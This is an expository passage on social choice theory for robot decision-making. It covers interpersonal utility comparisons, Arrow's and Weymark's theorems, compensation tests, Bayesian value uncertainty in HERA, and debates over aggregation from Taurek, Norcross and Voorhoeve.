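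d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, express such differences as conditions on a rule for ranking options. The ranking must stay the same under every change of scale that preserves the meaningful information. If gains are comparable between people but levels are not, the ranking must survive any change of the form

new utility of person i = αᵢ + β × old utility of person i, with β > 0.

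The constant αᵢ can differ from person to person, but β is the same for everyone. The table shows what several rules need when utilities measure how well off each person is.

| Rule | Within each person's scale | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto test | Order | Nothing |
| Baseline test | Order | Nothing |
| Utilitarian test | Sizes of gains | Comparable gains |
| Choose the option whose worst-off person does best | Order | Comparable levels |

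Doubling Ben's scale reversed the utilitarian verdict because it changed his unit and not Ann's. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities would not change any utilitarian verdict, because it raises the totals for both actions equally. But it would affect the rule about the worst-off person. With utilities of (10, 0) under X and (0, 6) under Y, the worst-off person has 0 either way. After the addition, the utilities are (10, 100) and (0, 106), so the worst-off person has 10 under X and 0 under Y, and the rule selects X. The Pareto test gives the same verdict after any change to either scale that keeps the order of its utilities. HERA's version of the test, which applies to consequences, uses only the sign of each utility.

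A designer might hope to manage with a common zero and no common unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that this is no better than having no comparability at all, provided the common zero is itself arbitrary, so that everyone's utilities can move up or down together. To see why, double Ann's utilities, add 1 to everyone's and then halve Ann's. Each step is allowed, but Ann's utilities have gone up by 0.5 and Ben's by 1, so the two scales no longer share a zero. (The argument would fail for a zero that nobody may shift.)

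### Arrow's dictator, the Pareto rule and the sum

Arrow, an American economist, asked in 1951 which rules could turn people's separate rankings into one overall ranking without interpersonal comparisons. As Sen sets them out, his conditions are:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher overall;
- no single person's preferences always decide the ranking;
- the ranking of any two options depends only on people's preferences between those two;
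- for every possible set of preferences, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls the result "startling" because each condition looks mild.

Cardinal utilities avoid the result only if they are also comparable. d'Aspremont and Gevers explain that the third condition, independence, restricts each comparison to two options, but comparing one gap in utility with another takes at least three points on a scale. If the modeller changes the unit and zero of Ann's scale, her 10 and 0 can become 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 7. Only her preference for X stays the same under every such change.

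The Pareto test avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it does not rank every pair of options. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, studies overall rankings that must be transitive but can leave pairs unranked. He also requires anonymity, which means that exchanging people's preferences makes no difference, and a stronger Pareto principle, under which an option ranks higher if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. He proves that only one rule satisfies these requirements and independence for every possible set of preferences. That rule ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when everyone finds it at least as good. The Pareto test permits the options that no other option beats under this rule.

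Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Ben, and a rule ranks X at least as high as Y although Ann prefers X and Ben prefers Y. Add options P and Q, so that Ann's ranking from best to worst is P, X, Y, Q and Ben's is Y, Q, P, X. Both prefer P to X and Y to Q, so the rule ranks P above X and Y above Q. Since it also ranks X at least as high as Y, by transitivity it ranks P above Q, although Ben prefers Q. Repeating this step with other options shows that the rule would follow Ann's preference whenever she and Ben disagree. But by anonymity, it would also have to follow Ben's preference whenever they disagree, which is impossible. The rule must therefore leave X and Y unranked relative to each other.

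This is a better argument for the Pareto test than that it needs little information. If interpersonal comparisons are impossible and the other conditions are right, no other rule is available. The result depends heavily on anonymity, though. Without it, and with Arrow's weaker Pareto principle, Weymark shows only that some group gets its way when its members agree, and that each member can block the others. The group could be Ann alone, which would make her a dictator.

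One could also call every unranked pair equally good. This makes the ranking complete, but "equally good" is no longer transitive. For instance, (2, 2) would be as good as (0, 3), and (0, 3) as good as (1, 1), yet (2, 2) is better than (1, 1) for both people. This doesn't affect a permissibility test, because the same options remain unbeaten.

Comparable gains change the result completely. According to a theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers, which they adapted from work by John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty, independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto principle then leave only the ranking by total utility. Their proof covers any number of people, but the main idea is visible in a comparison of (10, 0) with (4, 5):

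1. (4, 6) is better than (4, 5), because it is better for Ben and no worse for Ann.
2. (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10), because only the names have changed places.
3. To compare (0, 10) with (4, 6), subtract 6 from Ben's utility in both, which leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0). This is allowed because only gains are comparable, so the zero of Ben's scale means nothing.
4. (0, 4) is as good as (4, 0), again because only the names have changed places.

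So (10, 0) is as good as (4, 6) and better than (4, 5), which matches their totals of 10, 10 and 9.

An egalitarian should object to the third step. Ann and Ben are much more equal at (4, 6) than at (0, 10), and subtracting 6 hides this. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that their assumption about information builds in utilitarianism's indifference to how utility is distributed. The theorem therefore cannot persuade anyone who thinks that utility levels are also comparable.

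d'Aspremont and Gevers also prove a result for when people's utility levels can be compared but their gains cannot. With two further conditions, the only remaining rule is leximin, which ranks options by how well the worst-off person does and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. One condition says that people who are indifferent among all the options should not influence the ranking. The other excludes the reverse of leximin, which always favours the best-off. They suspect that anyone who accepts comparisons at all would most naturally accept both kinds. Neither theorem settles which rule to use in that case.

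### Rough comparisons

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that the literature had considered only full comparability and no comparability, although people often make judgements that fit neither. He developed a continuum of assumptions between the two. His Nobel lecture gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. We can make this judgement without matching everyone's utilities exactly.

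A comparison of utilities can be very rough and still settle whether one person's gain outweighs other people's losses. To use invented numbers, suppose Nero gains 100 units and a million other Romans lose 1 unit each. Even if each of Nero's units counts ten times over and each of the others' counts for only a tenth, his gain comes to 1,000 and their loss to 100,000.

In Sen's model, as Pivato describes it, the weights on people's utilities are unknown but lie within some range. One option is better than another if its weighted total is greater for every set of weights in the range. Suppose one unit of Ben's utility is worth k units of Ann's. Then X, which gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, has a weighted total of 10, and Y, which gives Ann 0 and Ben 6, has a weighted total of 6k.

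| Range of k | Weighted total of Y | Permitted options |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 6 | X |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 3 to 9 | X |
| 1 to 2 | 6 to 12 | X and Y |
| Exactly 2 | 12 | Y |
| Any positive number | Any positive number | X and Y |

The first and fourth rows are utilitarian tests. The last row is the Pareto test, because an option beats another for every positive k only if it is at least as good for both people and better for one. The tests in between are stricter than the Pareto test and more cautious than the utilitarian test. The designer only has to judge whether 1.67 lies inside the range.

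With three or more options, the designer must also decide when to forbid one. Suppose the options are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), and k can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. For every k, at least one of the other two options beats (1, 1), as shown earlier, but (4, 0) beats it only if k is below 3 and (0, 4) only if k is above 1/3. A robot will therefore permit (1, 1) if it forbids an option only when a single alternative is better for every k in the range, but will forbid (1, 1) if it requires an option to be best for some k. The first rule follows Sen's ranking more closely and keeps the connection with the Pareto test.

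Rough comparisons of utility are enough for many public decisions. Pivato gives the examples of moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. A household robot will more often face conflicts between people with similar amounts at stake, where a cautious range permits either option.

The range is open to dispute. Sen notes that if interpersonal comparisons are matters of opinion, combining different people's opinions about them looks like another problem of social choice. A designer could ask several people to estimate k and use a range that includes all their answers. But one respondent like the Brahmin would widen the range tenfold and bring the test much closer to the Pareto test.

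Economists still work on incomplete rankings of this sort. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies Sen's idea to disagreements about how much inequality matters, as in climate policy or pandemic response. The ranking may be incomplete, but it must still obey the strong Pareto principle and favour transfers from better-off to worse-off people.

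### Scales calculated from the options

A designer who wants a definite answer may prefer a formula that puts everyone on the same scale. The simplest is zero-to-one scaling, which gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1 and spaces the others in proportion. If Ann's and Ben's utilities are (10, 0) for option X, (4, 5) for Y and (0, 6) for Z, the totals are 10, 9 and 6, so X wins. After scaling, Ann's utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.83 and 1. The totals are now 1, 1.23 and 1, so Y wins.

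Suppose we add an option W, which gives Ann 0 and Ben −30. X, Y and Z all dominate W, so neither test would permit it. Ann's scaled utilities stay the same, but Ben's scale now runs from −30 to 6.

| Option | Original utilities | Scaled total without W | Scaled total with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | 1.00 | 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 |
| Y | (4, 5) | 1.23 | 0.4 + 0.97 = 1.37 |
| Z | (0, 6) | 1.00 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
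| W | (0, −30) | – | 0 |

X wins, although nothing about X, Y or Z has changed. The terrible option, W, makes the differences between Ben's other options look small, so his preferences among them count for less. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which matters in practice because anyone who wanted the robot to favour Ann could list an option that would be dreadful for Ben and that nobody would choose. The Pareto test permits X, Y and Z with or without W.

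Even with a fixed list, the formula can give absurd results. Suppose one option gives Ann her favourite biscuit but breaks Ben's arm, while the other gives Ann her second favourite and leaves Ben unharmed. Zero-to-one scaling assigns Ann and Ben utilities of (1, 0) under the first option and (0, 1) under the second. The totals tie, so the robot may choose either.

The designer can avoid both problems by scaling each person's utility between the worst and best lives that person could have, instead of between the worst and best options on the list. The biscuit then counts for very little, and W makes no difference as long as −30 is not worse than the worst life. But this method treats the distance from worst to best as the same for everyone. If illness means that Ben's best possible life is only slightly better than his worst, small improvements for him will count as much as large ones for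 Ann. One could defend this as fair, just as it is fair to give everyone one vote, but it would be a decision about how much people should count, not a measurement of what they gain.

Variance scaling divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the person's average. It uses every option, not only the best and worst. In the example it fails in the same way, because adding W changes the winner from Y to X. The totals for X, Y and Z are 2.43, 2.88 and 2.29 without W, and 2.44, 1.32 and 0.41 with it. Listing the same option twice also changes the standard deviation, a fault that zero-to-one scaling lacks.

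Another idea, from the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit. This unit does not depend on the list of options. However, a person who notices more differences does not necessarily care more. If Ann can tell apart forty room temperatures between freezing and comfortable and Ben can tell apart only ten, a robot using this unit to control the heating would count her comfort four times as much as his, even though he may be just as miserable in the cold.

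The service robot described by Reichert and colleagues in 2026 does not need a common scale, because it adds scores only within one user's profile. Suppose Alice's profile gives her claim 7 and Bob's 2, while Bob's profile gives his claim 6 and Alice's 3. Adding across the profiles would give Alice 10 and Bob 8, but if Bob's profile used numbers twice as large, Alice would have 13 and Bob 14. The robot uses its fallback rule instead of these sums, so Bob gains nothing by doubling his numbers. This is close to a Pareto test that treats each profile as a separate criterion.

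### Compensation

Economists who accepted Robbins's criticism still wanted to recommend policies that made some people worse off. *Values in Economic Science* dates their "New Welfare Economics" to 1939 and counts the elimination of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations. That year, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed testing whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

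Suppose Ann would pay up to £100 to have X instead of Y, and Ben would accept X instead of Y if he were paid at least £60. If Ann paid Ben £80, both would prefer X with the payment to Y. By the Kaldor–Hicks test, X is therefore an improvement on Y, even if Ann never pays Ben. The test doesn't compare their utilities, and it may give a different answer from the utilitarian test because how much people would pay depends on how much they have. If Ann is rich and Ben is poor, £100 may mean less to her than £60 means to him.

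Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) say that the compensation criterion lacks ethical content, because the possibility of compensation is not very relevant if nobody actually pays it. They accept that approving only policies that harm no one is uncomfortable, because such policies are rare and rejecting all others amounts to defending the status quo.

A robot can easily put this objection into practice. If the robot can arrange the payment, "X with £80 for Ben" is one of its options. That option dominates Y, so the ordinary Pareto test rules out Y. If the robot cannot arrange the payment, Ben will not get the money, so the robot has no reason to act as though he will.

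The test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose a robot can fetch one of two boxes of groceries. Box 1 gives Ann two loaves and Ben one cheese. Box 2 gives Ann one loaf and Ben two cheeses. Both people prefer a loaf and a cheese to two of the same item, and two of the same item to one.

- Start from box 1 and consider box 2. Ben could give Ann one of his two cheeses. She would have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would have one cheese, as he does with box 1. Box 2 is therefore an improvement.
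- Start from box 2 and consider box 1. Ann could give Ben one of her two loaves. He would have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would have one loaf, as she does with box 2. Box 1 is therefore an improvement.

By this test, each box is better than the other. Scitovsky's remedy was to recommend a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails, which here means recommending neither box. If Ann and Ben will not share, both boxes pass the Pareto test and there is no contradiction. If the robot can move a loaf or a cheese itself, each box with a transfer dominates the other box without one, so both boxes fail the Pareto test as packed.

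### Uncertainty about values

A robot that does not know the right scale can hold several models at once, as HERA does in the earlier example of baking a cake or killing three people. A cake is worth +1 or −1 in each of the four models, and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3. After each reaction that the robot observes, Lindner and colleagues update the probability of each model M by Bayes' rule:

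new probability of M = η × L × old probability of M.

L is the probability of the observation if M is true (0.8 if M agrees with the reaction, otherwise 0.2), and η scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. If somebody condemns a death after the praise for a cake, the robot starts from the second row of the table below. It multiplies the first two probabilities by 0.8 and the last two by 0.2, which gives 0.08, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08. These add up to 0.50, so it divides each by 0.50.

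| | Both bad | Only cakes good | Only deaths good | Both good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After condemnation of a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Does the utilitarian test permit killing? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the Pareto test permit killing? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The robot's belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which the test permits it. For killing, the final figure is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 under the utilitarian test and 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.36 under the Pareto test. Praise for a cake leaves the utilitarian figure at 0.50 but lowers the Pareto figure from 0.75 to 0.60. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experiments with people could test whether utilitarians really learn less from the praise.

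A robot that maximised expected utility would react differently to the praise. It would value the cake at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and the deaths at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0, so it would already prefer to bake. But this average makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same in all four models. Doubling every number in one model could change the average but not HERA's belief in permissibility. HERA counts only verdicts, so it avoids the problem of comparing one theory of value with another, which resembles the problem of comparing Ann with Ben.

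The same method can represent doubt about Ben's scale. Suppose the robot faces the original choice between X (10, 0) and Y (0, 6) and has two equally likely models, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 2. Under the utilitarian test, its belief that X is permissible is 0.50, and its belief that Y is permissible is also 0.50. Under the Pareto test, both beliefs are 1.

HERA's updating rule cannot improve on the 0.50, because L depends only on whether a utility is above or below zero. Both models agree that Y is good for Ben, so his praise for it has a probability of 0.8 in each and gives the robot no evidence about k. A designer could change the rule so that strong praise indicates a large utility, but the robot would then give Ben's gains more weight if he was effusive and less if he was reserved. To correct for that, it would have to know whether he praises Y so warmly because he gains more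 from it than Ann would or because he is a more expressive person, which is the comparison it was trying to learn.

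## Whether gains to some people can outweigh losses to others

Suppose that a robot can either give Ann 10 units of utility or give Ben and Cat 6 each, and that a unit is worth the same to all three. Ann has more at stake than either Ben or Cat, so a robot that compared people in pairs would help Ann. The utilitarian test adds Ben's and Cat's gains to get 12, so it requires the robot to help them instead. Combining different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement is called aggregation. Someone can accept every comparison between two people and still object to aggregation, because no one in the example gets 12 units.

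John Rawls made the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It can make sense to endure a dentist's drill for healthy teeth, because the person who feels the pain also gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one person, and so fails to take the distinction between people seriously. Utilitarians can point to Harsanyi's theorem, which derives the sum without treating society as a person. A follower of Rawls might answer that the theorem does treat society as a person, because it requires the moral ranking to obey axioms designed for one person's choices.

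The philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), thought that adding people's claims together and comparing them one at a time each count everyone fully and equally. He saw no need to choose between the two methods and expected a plausible morality to show the influence of both.

### One life against five

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) went further than Rawls by denying that a rescuer must save five people rather than one. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs a fifth of it.

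Taurek starts from the case where David is the rescuer's friend and the five are strangers. He thinks the rescuer may give David the drug. But merely liking someone is too weak a reason to cancel a serious obligation. If the five had a contract for the drug, for example, the rescuer would have to give it to them however much he liked David. So if liking David is enough to make saving him permissible, there was never an obligation to save the five.

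Taurek then supposes that the drug belongs to David and that someone urges him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one. David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the others can say the same about theirs, but there is no further person for whom all five deaths are worse. Taurek makes the same point about pain: "Suffering is not additive in this way." If many people each have a minor headache, no one experiences a migraine. When the rescuer has no favourite, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance.

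Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines a related argument of Taurek's about choosing between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm may save it rather than the other person's life. If a third party's duties must match the owner's, the third party has no duty to save the life either. That conclusion is hard to believe, and the mistake seems to be the premise that their duties must match. People may give their own bodies some priority, but a bystander gives up nothing by saving the life. A robot with no body or friends to protect is in the bystander's position, so Taurek's argument from friendship has even less force for it.

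Parfit also replies that equal concern is itself a reason to count. If one person's death is bad, another person's death is just as bad, and the two together are worse, even if nobody experiences both. The difficulty with the coin toss is that it gives David a 0.5 chance of being saved whether there is one stranger or five, so removing four of the five strangers would not change what the rescuer does.

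T. M. Scanlon shares Taurek's suspicion of adding up different people's harms. But Tomlin (2017) reports in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon also objected that a rule which doesn't require saving the larger group fails to give each person's claim the same moral force. One can therefore compare people individually and still favor the larger group when the harms are equal.

Taurek's view agrees with the Pareto test in simple cases, since both permit the robot to save either David or the five. However, Taurek has to leave the two options unranked. Calling them equally good would raise the earlier problem with transitivity, because saving David would then be as good as saving all five and as good as saving only four of them.

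### Small harms to very many people

The case for counting is strongest when the harms are equal, and counting is much harder to accept when they are very different. Fisher and colleagues use an example of Scanlon's to show what a machine would have to reason about. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match. His injury will get no worse if they wait an hour for the match to end.

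Scanlon thought Jones should be freed from the electric shocks at once, however many people were watching the match that the rescue would interrupt. Under the utilitarian test, the robot must wait if the audience is large enough. If, for illustration, the interruption reduces each viewer's utility by 1 unit and the extra shocks reduce Jones's by 10,000, the robot must rescue Jones at once when 9,999 people are watching but wait when 10,001 are. Raising Jones's loss to a billion units only increases the audience needed to justify waiting. The modeller could set the viewers' loss to 0, but the test would then allow the robot to interrupt the match for no reason.

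In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) accepts an extreme form of this implication, arguing that a person may kill an innocent stranger to prevent a large enough finite number of mild headaches. He reasons that enough mild headaches are together worse than one mildly sprained ankle, enough such sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through increasingly severe harms up to mutilation, which is worse than one death if enough people suffer it. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than one death.

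Someone who rejects this conclusion must deny either one of the steps or transitivity. Denying a step means holding that no number of slightly lesser harms can outweigh a particular harm on the list. If that harm is death, the obvious candidate, then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of everybody else in the universe. Norcross finds that incredible, and it is hard to defend. The argument requires a finite list of steps, because ever-smaller increases in severity might never reach death, but his list of familiar injuries seems to meet that condition.

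The number of headaches needed to outweigh one death could be enormous. If there are six steps between a headache and a death, and each step needs a thousand of the lesser harm to outweigh one of the greater, the total is 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, which is more than a hundred million headaches for every person alive. With only three steps, a billion headaches would be enough. A designer who accepts Norcross's conclusion therefore still has to get the ratios right, because they determine whether a robot could ever encounter such a case.

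Norcross also considers the reply that headaches and deaths cannot be compared. This reply doesn't support the rule the objector wants, one that forbids the killing and permits the headaches. If neither outcome is better and they are not equally good, a rule that requires an act to be at least as good as every alternative forbids both acts, while a rule that requires only that no alternative be better permits both. The Pareto test has the second, more permissive form. For the utilitarian test the two forms are equivalent, because any two totals can be compared.

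To make his conclusion easier to accept, Norcross compares it with speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives each year, yet most people do not think that the government is obliged to impose one, although the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. He then looks for a difference between the two cases:

- Nobody can identify the victims of higher limits. But a governor who kills the unknown survivors of a disaster with a bomb does as much wrong as one who finds out their names first.
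- Drivers accept the risk and benefit from the roads. But some of the victims are children, pedestrians or people who die from the extra pollution.
- Raising the limit lets people die, while the headache case involves killing. But to block the argument altogether, one killing would have to be worse than letting any number of people die.

These answers are good, but they address each objection separately. A critic could say that the risks of driving are acceptable because most people share them, benefit from them and can partly avoid them, even if none of these facts is enough on its own.

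Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues for the same conclusion using small risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since on average five of them would die. It also seems better for each of the five million to run this risk than to have a headache for a day. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

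The argument is weakest where it compares the risk with the headache. Each of the five million people might reasonably prefer a tiny risk of death to the headache. But when the consequences are known, the robot can identify the particular people who will die, and they would all choose the headache. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the argument depends on applying the Pareto principle to lotteries.

### Counting only sufficiently strong claims

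Many people want to say that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but that no number of headaches can. Philosophers call this position limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gave it a precise form under the name "Aggregate Relevant Claims". His rule works as follows:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them together.
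3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

So the rule adds claims together only after discarding the weak ones. In the transmitter room, Jones's claim would presumably make the viewers' claims irrelevant, however many viewers there were.

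The difficulty is deciding which weaker claims are relevant to a stronger one. Voorhoeve proposes imagining that one has the weaker claim, and that one cares about oneself as much as morality allows and about strangers as little as it requires. Someone about to become paraplegic may use his own resources to cure himself rather than save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a headache is not relevant to death. Voorhoeve uses these permissions to decide which claims can be added together, whereas Taurek relied on similar ones to argue that the number of people helped never matters.

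The philosopher John Halstead objects that this reconciliation of the two approaches is ad hoc. Voorhoeve replies that ethics always works by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they support each other. His reply is reasonable, but this method makes the theory depend heavily on the judgements it is meant to explain. The line is also less definite than a programmer would like, because people disagree about how much they may favour themselves.

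There is some evidence that the judgements are common. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents said whether any number of cases of paraplegia should take priority over a young adult's life, and whether any number of mild headaches should.

| Can enough cases outweigh one life? | Share of respondents | View that gives this answer |
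|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% | Limited aggregation |
| Paraplegia no, headaches no | 31.2% | Always help the worst-off |
| Paraplegia yes, headaches yes | 4.1% | Utilitarianism |
| Paraplegia no, headaches yes | 0.8% | None of these |

About one in twenty-five respondents gave the utilitarian answer. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative even of philosophers, since people interested in the topic were more likely to take part. Respondents also had to consider any number, however large, and few people can imagine 10¹⁸ headaches.

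Daniel Hausman objected that limited aggregation would condemn every existing public health system, because they all spend money on minor ailments that could go to saving lives. Voorhoeve answers that a minor ailment sometimes turns into a serious one, as when a cold leads to a dangerous lung infection. Taxpayers may also contribute more to a system that treats their minor ailments, in which case treating them takes no money away from saving lives. For cases where the two do compete, he cites the public outrage in 1990 when Oregon officials ranked capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. The outrage fits his theory, but it fits equally well with the view that preventing death always comes first.

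### Adding an option or a person

Voorhoeve discusses an example in which a rescuer can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Suppose that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, and that the larger group wins whenever its claims are relevant. The verdict then depends on the list of options:

| Available options | Option the rule requires |
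|---|---|
| Death or paraplegia | Prevent the paraplegia |
| Paraplegia or fingers | Save the fingers |
| Death or fingers | Prevent the death |
| All three | Prevent the paraplegia |

When the rescuer can prevent only the paraplegia or the finger injuries, the rule forbids preventing the paraplegia. If he can also prevent the death, the rule requires him to prevent the paraplegia instead, even though he then lets the dying person die. Under the utilitarian and Pareto tests, a new option can make an old one impermissible but can never make a forbidden one permissible, because the option that had a higher total or dominated it is still available.

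Critics find it odd that the rescuer would have to find out whether he could save the dying person when he knows he wouldn't do so anyway. Voorhoeve replies that promises work the same way. Suppose you have a spare room and may decline to lend it to an asylum seeker. Then a friend asks for the room, which you once promised him. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may take in the asylum seeker instead of your friend, because that does so much good. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even though you end up breaking it. Likewise, he says, saving fingers while someone dies would be disrespectful to the dying person, but preventing paraplegia would not.

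The reply shows that this pattern isn't necessarily irrational. A designer should still worry about it, because whoever writes the list can change the robot's choice by adding a rescue that the robot will never carry out.

Voorhoeve's rule does at least always select an option, because it decides which claims are relevant to the whole choice before it adds them up. Without this step, a robot may have no permissible option if it can act only when no alternative is better. Norcross describes a trolley driver who judges one death better than a million broken legs, the broken legs better than ten billion headaches, and the headaches better than one death. The driver can press a button to choose any one of the three, and if he does nothing, all three happen. Whatever he does, he judges another option better.

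Tomlin raises a more serious problem that can arise with only two options. His cases involve groups whose members have different claims. Severe impairment is relevant to death and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment, but mild impairment is not relevant to death. For example, suppose the strengths are 1,000 for death, 102 for severe impairment and 30 for mild impairment, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the claim that sets the standard.

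A lifeboat can reach group A, where 100 people face mild impairment, or group B, where 10 face severe impairment. All the claims are relevant, and they total 3,000 for A and 1,020 for B, so the crew head for A. Then they learn that somebody in A is also dying. If the strongest claim in either group sets the standard for relevance, the mild claims no longer count. That leaves 1,000 for A against 1,020 for B, so the crew must turn round and leave group A because it contains somebody in greater need.

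One could instead compare each claim only with the claims of the other group. The mild claims in A then still count, because the strongest claim in the other group is severe impairment, and the boat continues. But this version fails in another case. Suppose A contains one dying person and B contains 10 people facing severe impairment, so B wins by 1,020 to 1,000. Add one person with mild impairment to A and a billion such people to B. The new claim in A counts because the strongest claim in B is severe impairment, but the billion new claims in B don't count because someone in A is dying. A now wins by 1,030 to 1,020.

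Tomlin also tries letting every claim count if it is at least as strong as some relevant claim. This handles both cases but creates a new problem. One dying person should take priority over 40 people facing mild impairment, whose claims are irrelevant to his. If one more person with mild impairment joins the dying person, that claim is relevant to the equally strong claims of the 40, so all the mild claims now count. The 40 then win by 1,200 to 1,030, and the dying person is not saved because a claim was added to his side.

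In a doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) develops limited aggregation and defends it against the main objections. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* responds to Joe Horton's argument that every version of the view has one of two unacceptable results. In some versions, a winning group can lose after it gains more and stronger claims. In others, two losing groups, once combined, can beat the combination of the two groups that beat them. According to the article, the first result would be devastating but a careful version can avoid it, while the second is unavoidable but tolerable. For a robot, the second result would mean that handling two emergencies as one decision could reverse both verdicts.

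### The rival tests on one table

All these views can serve as permissibility tests. Besides the sum of utilities, two simple tests are common. The maximin test permits the options in which the worst-off person does best. A priority test, based on prioritarianism, transforms each person's utility with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root or the logarithm, and permits the options with the greatest total of transformed utilities.

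Suppose the robot has three options for Ann, Ben and Cat, and that their utilities are fully comparable.

| Option | Ann, Ben, Cat | Sum | Worst-off person | Sum of natural logarithms | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 9, 1 | 19 | 1 | 4.39 | No |
| Q | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5 | 4.83 | No |
| R | 6, 6, 4 | 16 | 4 | 4.97 | No |
| Permitted | | P | Q | R | P, Q and R |

Going from Q to R gives Ann and Ben 1 unit each and takes 1 unit from Cat. Going from R to P gives them 3 each and takes 3 from Cat. The sum favours Ann and Ben in both moves, and maximin favours Cat in both. The logarithms favour Ann and Ben in the first move, where Cat loses a little, but favour Cat in the second, where she would lose a lot.

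Not every priority test selects R. Adding the square roots of people's utilities gives 7.00 for P, 6.71 for Q and 6.90 for R, so P wins. A function that gives much more priority to the badly off, such as −1/u³, where u is a person's utility, selects Q. A designer who decides to give priority to the worse-off still has to decide how much, and that decision can lead to any of the three options.

The tests also need different information. If the modeller doubles Cat's utilities, R still has the highest total of logarithms, because doubling adds the same amount to each option's total. The maximin choice changes from Q to R, and the plain sums all become 20. If the modeller instead adds 10 to everyone's utility, the logarithmic choice changes to P, while the sum and maximin choices stay the same. A logarithmic test therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad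 for the person living it.

Voorhoeve's rule doesn't apply directly to the table, because he restricts it to options that give each person either their best or their worst outcome, and R gives outcomes in between. If the choice is only between P and Q, each person has 4 units at stake. Their claims are probably all close enough in strength to be relevant, so the verdict depends on how much extra weight Cat gets for being worse off.

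Unlike the other tests in the table, plain maximin can permit an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. If a fourth option gave (5, 9, 9), maximin would permit both it and Q, although Q is worse for two people. In the trolley case, maximin permits both of the bystander's options because somebody dies either way. Leximin breaks both ties, forbidding Q and requiring the bystander to throw the switch.

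The Pareto test permits each side's favourite option because it doesn't weigh Cat's loss against the others' gains. It can still rule out an option such as (4, 4, 3), which R dominates and every test in the table forbids. This makes it useful to people who disagree about aggregation, but it doesn't give them a compromise or protect Cat. A robot would pass the test if it took P, which would leave her with 1 unit when she could have had 5.

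### What people expect of robots

Many people seem to think that robots should follow different rules from people, although none of these arguments implies that. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In their story, a runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it so that it kills one instead. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

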